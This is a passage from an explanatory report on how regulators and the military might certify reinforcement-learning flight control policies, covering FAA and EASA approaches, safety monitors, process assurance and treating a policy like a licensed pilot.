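EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its own rules. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the network installed on the aircraft.

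### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects, starting with ones where a failure would do little harm. Its first example is a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, which uses a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm to suggest an efficient altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its training data, its test results and the conditions it was meant for, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough at level D. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

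Level D avoids much of the difficulty because it omits the steps that don't work for a neural network. At that level, DO-178C requires tests against the main software requirements, but it doesn't require engineers to trace each line of code or measure coverage.

The FAA has also told industry that it wants evidence about a network's properties, including how closely the outputs match the expected ones, how large the errors are, how sensitive the output is to small input changes, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

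A cruise-level adviser fits the FAA's list because the older algorithm supplies an expected answer for every input. A goal-directed policy has no expected answers to compare against, so nobody can measure the error in a dogfighting agent's roll command, for example. Training a network to copy a planner, as Pasetsky and colleagues propose for balloons, would fit the list better because engineers could compare each command with the planner's. They would still have to show that the planner was safe and that small copying errors didn't build up.

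Covering the range of inputs is also harder for flight control. Dividing the range of each of MonoRace's 24 inputs into ten intervals gives $10^{24}$ combinations. A billion one-minute simulated flights at 500 steps per second produce $3 \times 10^{13}$ observations. Even if every observation fell in a different combination, they would cover only about one combination in 30 billion. Many combinations can't occur in flight, but engineers would have to show which ones.

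The FAA roadmap doesn't discuss reinforcement learning. It treats learning in flight as a research topic, because engineers can't approve each new version of a network that keeps changing. In 2024, it estimated that agreed methods for highly critical systems that have finished learning might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also covers autonomous flight control and still recommends developing new standards and certification processes.

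| | Reinforcement learning | Critical functions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's second concept paper | Not fully addressed | Levels A and B excluded at first | In use through special conditions |
| EASA's proposed rules | To be added later | Human assistance and teaming only | Comment period closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's third concept paper | Yes | Includes advanced automation | Draft; comment period closed in August 2026 |
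| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Left to second issue | Up to level C | Target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Not discussed | Low-criticality functions first | In use, project by project |

### How the military approves its own aircraft

The FAA doesn't certify US military aircraft. Each service has its own airworthiness authority, which checks an aircraft against technical criteria and approves it for flight within stated limits. If the aircraft falls short, an official can formally accept the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. An airliner manufacturer can't ask anyone to accept a greater chance of a crash because the mission is important.

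The services can therefore fly an unverified policy if something else makes the flight safe enough. On the X-62A, the safety trips and the safety pilot did this. Agents have also flown a standard Gripen E, a converted F-16 and an uncrewed XQ-58.

All of these were tests or demonstrations. A test approval can be limited to one aircraft, one piece of airspace, good weather and a specially trained crew. Approval for service would have to cover ordinary squadrons, worn aircraft and bad weather, without a test team watching. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system has that approval, but engineers wrote its rules by hand. The military route therefore shows how to gain experience with a learned policy, but not yet what evidence would be enough to put one into everyday use.

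The civil and military routes are more similar for experiments. The FAA also encourages developers to try AI on experimental aircraft and small drones, without the evidence that an airliner would need.

### Assuring the learning process

EASA and the joint committee want to judge a network largely by how engineers trained it. DO-178C already takes this approach to hand-written software. A good training process at least gives engineers reasons to expect sound behaviour in cases they didn't test.

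*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the approach to trial-and-error learning. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A safety argument for an aircraft would be harder to make, since a wheeled vehicle can usually stop when something goes wrong.

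The FAA makes the best objection, that a good process doesn't guarantee a good network. The policies that Marquis and colleagues trained in the same way differed widely in how well they flew. Engineers can also test the particular network they install, as EASA requires, but for the most critical functions these tests can't provide enough evidence, so engineers must rely on the process for much of their argument. People trust DO-178C because of its decades in service, and training by reinforcement learning has no comparable record in civil aviation.

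### Certifying the monitor

Hobbs and colleagues recommend putting a verified monitor around the policy, and ASTM's F3269 describes how to do it. The main advantage for certification is that the critical software becomes small and conventional. Under ARP4754, aviation's system standard, if two independent parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophic hazard, one can be as low as level C when the other meets level A. A level A monitor could therefore, in principle, lower the policy to level C, the highest level that the new joint standard covers, though the first edition of that standard would still exclude reinforcement learning.

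That depends on real independence, which a shared position estimate would undermine. EASA has also ruled out lowering a network's level just because it is part of a larger system, so applicants would have to justify the division.

The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe flight isn't the primary system. A fighter still needs the learned policy because a backup that levels the wings and climbs can't win a dogfight. The answer is less clear for a cargo aircraft. If the backup can fly the whole route and land, the operator may gain little from the policy. If the backup can only circle at a safe height, the aircraft needs another system to land it before it runs out of fuel.

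The regulations also require a system to perform its intended function, and a monitor that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground doesn't show that the policy will fly it to its destination. Using a monitor is the most practical approach for test flights, where it has worked on the X-62A. For passenger service, a monitor would reduce but not eliminate the evidence needed about the policy.

### Qualifying the policy as a pilot

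Examiners license pilots by watching them fly, not by inspecting their brains, so a policy could perhaps earn approval in the same way. The Air Combat Evolution programme used part of this idea when it judged its agents by the norms that human pilots follow. The FAA's roadmap also allows for an industry standard on black-box validation, for validating some networks by their inputs and outputs alone.

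A policy is in some ways easier to examine than a person. Engineers can test it in a million simulated emergencies. Every copy is identical, so flight hours from a whole fleet count as evidence about the same policy, but every copy also has the same faults.

In its roadmap, the FAA rejects the comparison with a pilot. It treats AI as an algorithm, states that "AI cannot be a copilot", and notes that AI malfunctions differ from a person's. A US airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying for a full licence. By the rule of three, even 1,500 faultless hours would show only that serious errors happen less than once in 500 hours. Examiners can accept so little flying because they know a lot about people, including that a pilot who lands well in a 10-knot crosswind won't dive into the ground in an 11-knot one.

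That assumption isn't justified for learned policies. Zanatta's most narrowly trained policy rarely crashed in its familiar layout but often crashed in a new one. Test results are therefore good evidence of how a learned policy will behave in the situations tested, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in others.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A licence makes the pilot answerable for the flight, whereas responsibility for a policy stays with the company that designed it.

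### What civil developers have chosen

Civil developers have mostly avoided using machine learning to control aircraft. Garmin Autoland uses hand-written decision trees, and in CNN's account of Merlin's test flight, the learned component handled speech. Collins chose a system that advises pilots, who are free to ignore it.

The first European candidates are similar. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names runway-overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Daedalean's landing guidance also uses neural networks to interpret camera images. In September, the finalists in an EASA competition included a cockpit system that helps crews compare their options. AVweb quotes its developer,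 Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

The certification rules encourage these choices, since advice and detection can have low assurance levels and engineers can usually say what the right answer would have been. But the rules probably aren't the only reason. It is very hard to write rules by hand that recognise an aircraft in a camera image, but conventional autopilots already hold a heading and fly an approach well without learning. An airliner also gains little from turning as hard as a racing drone. A developer who replaced the autopilot with a learned policy would take on the hardest certification problem for a small improvement in flying.

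Small drones are the most likely exception. They can benefit from agility, and a crash usually does less harm. If the FAA accepts level D for a system that could cause a small drone to lose control, a learned policy would face far fewer requirements it can't meet.
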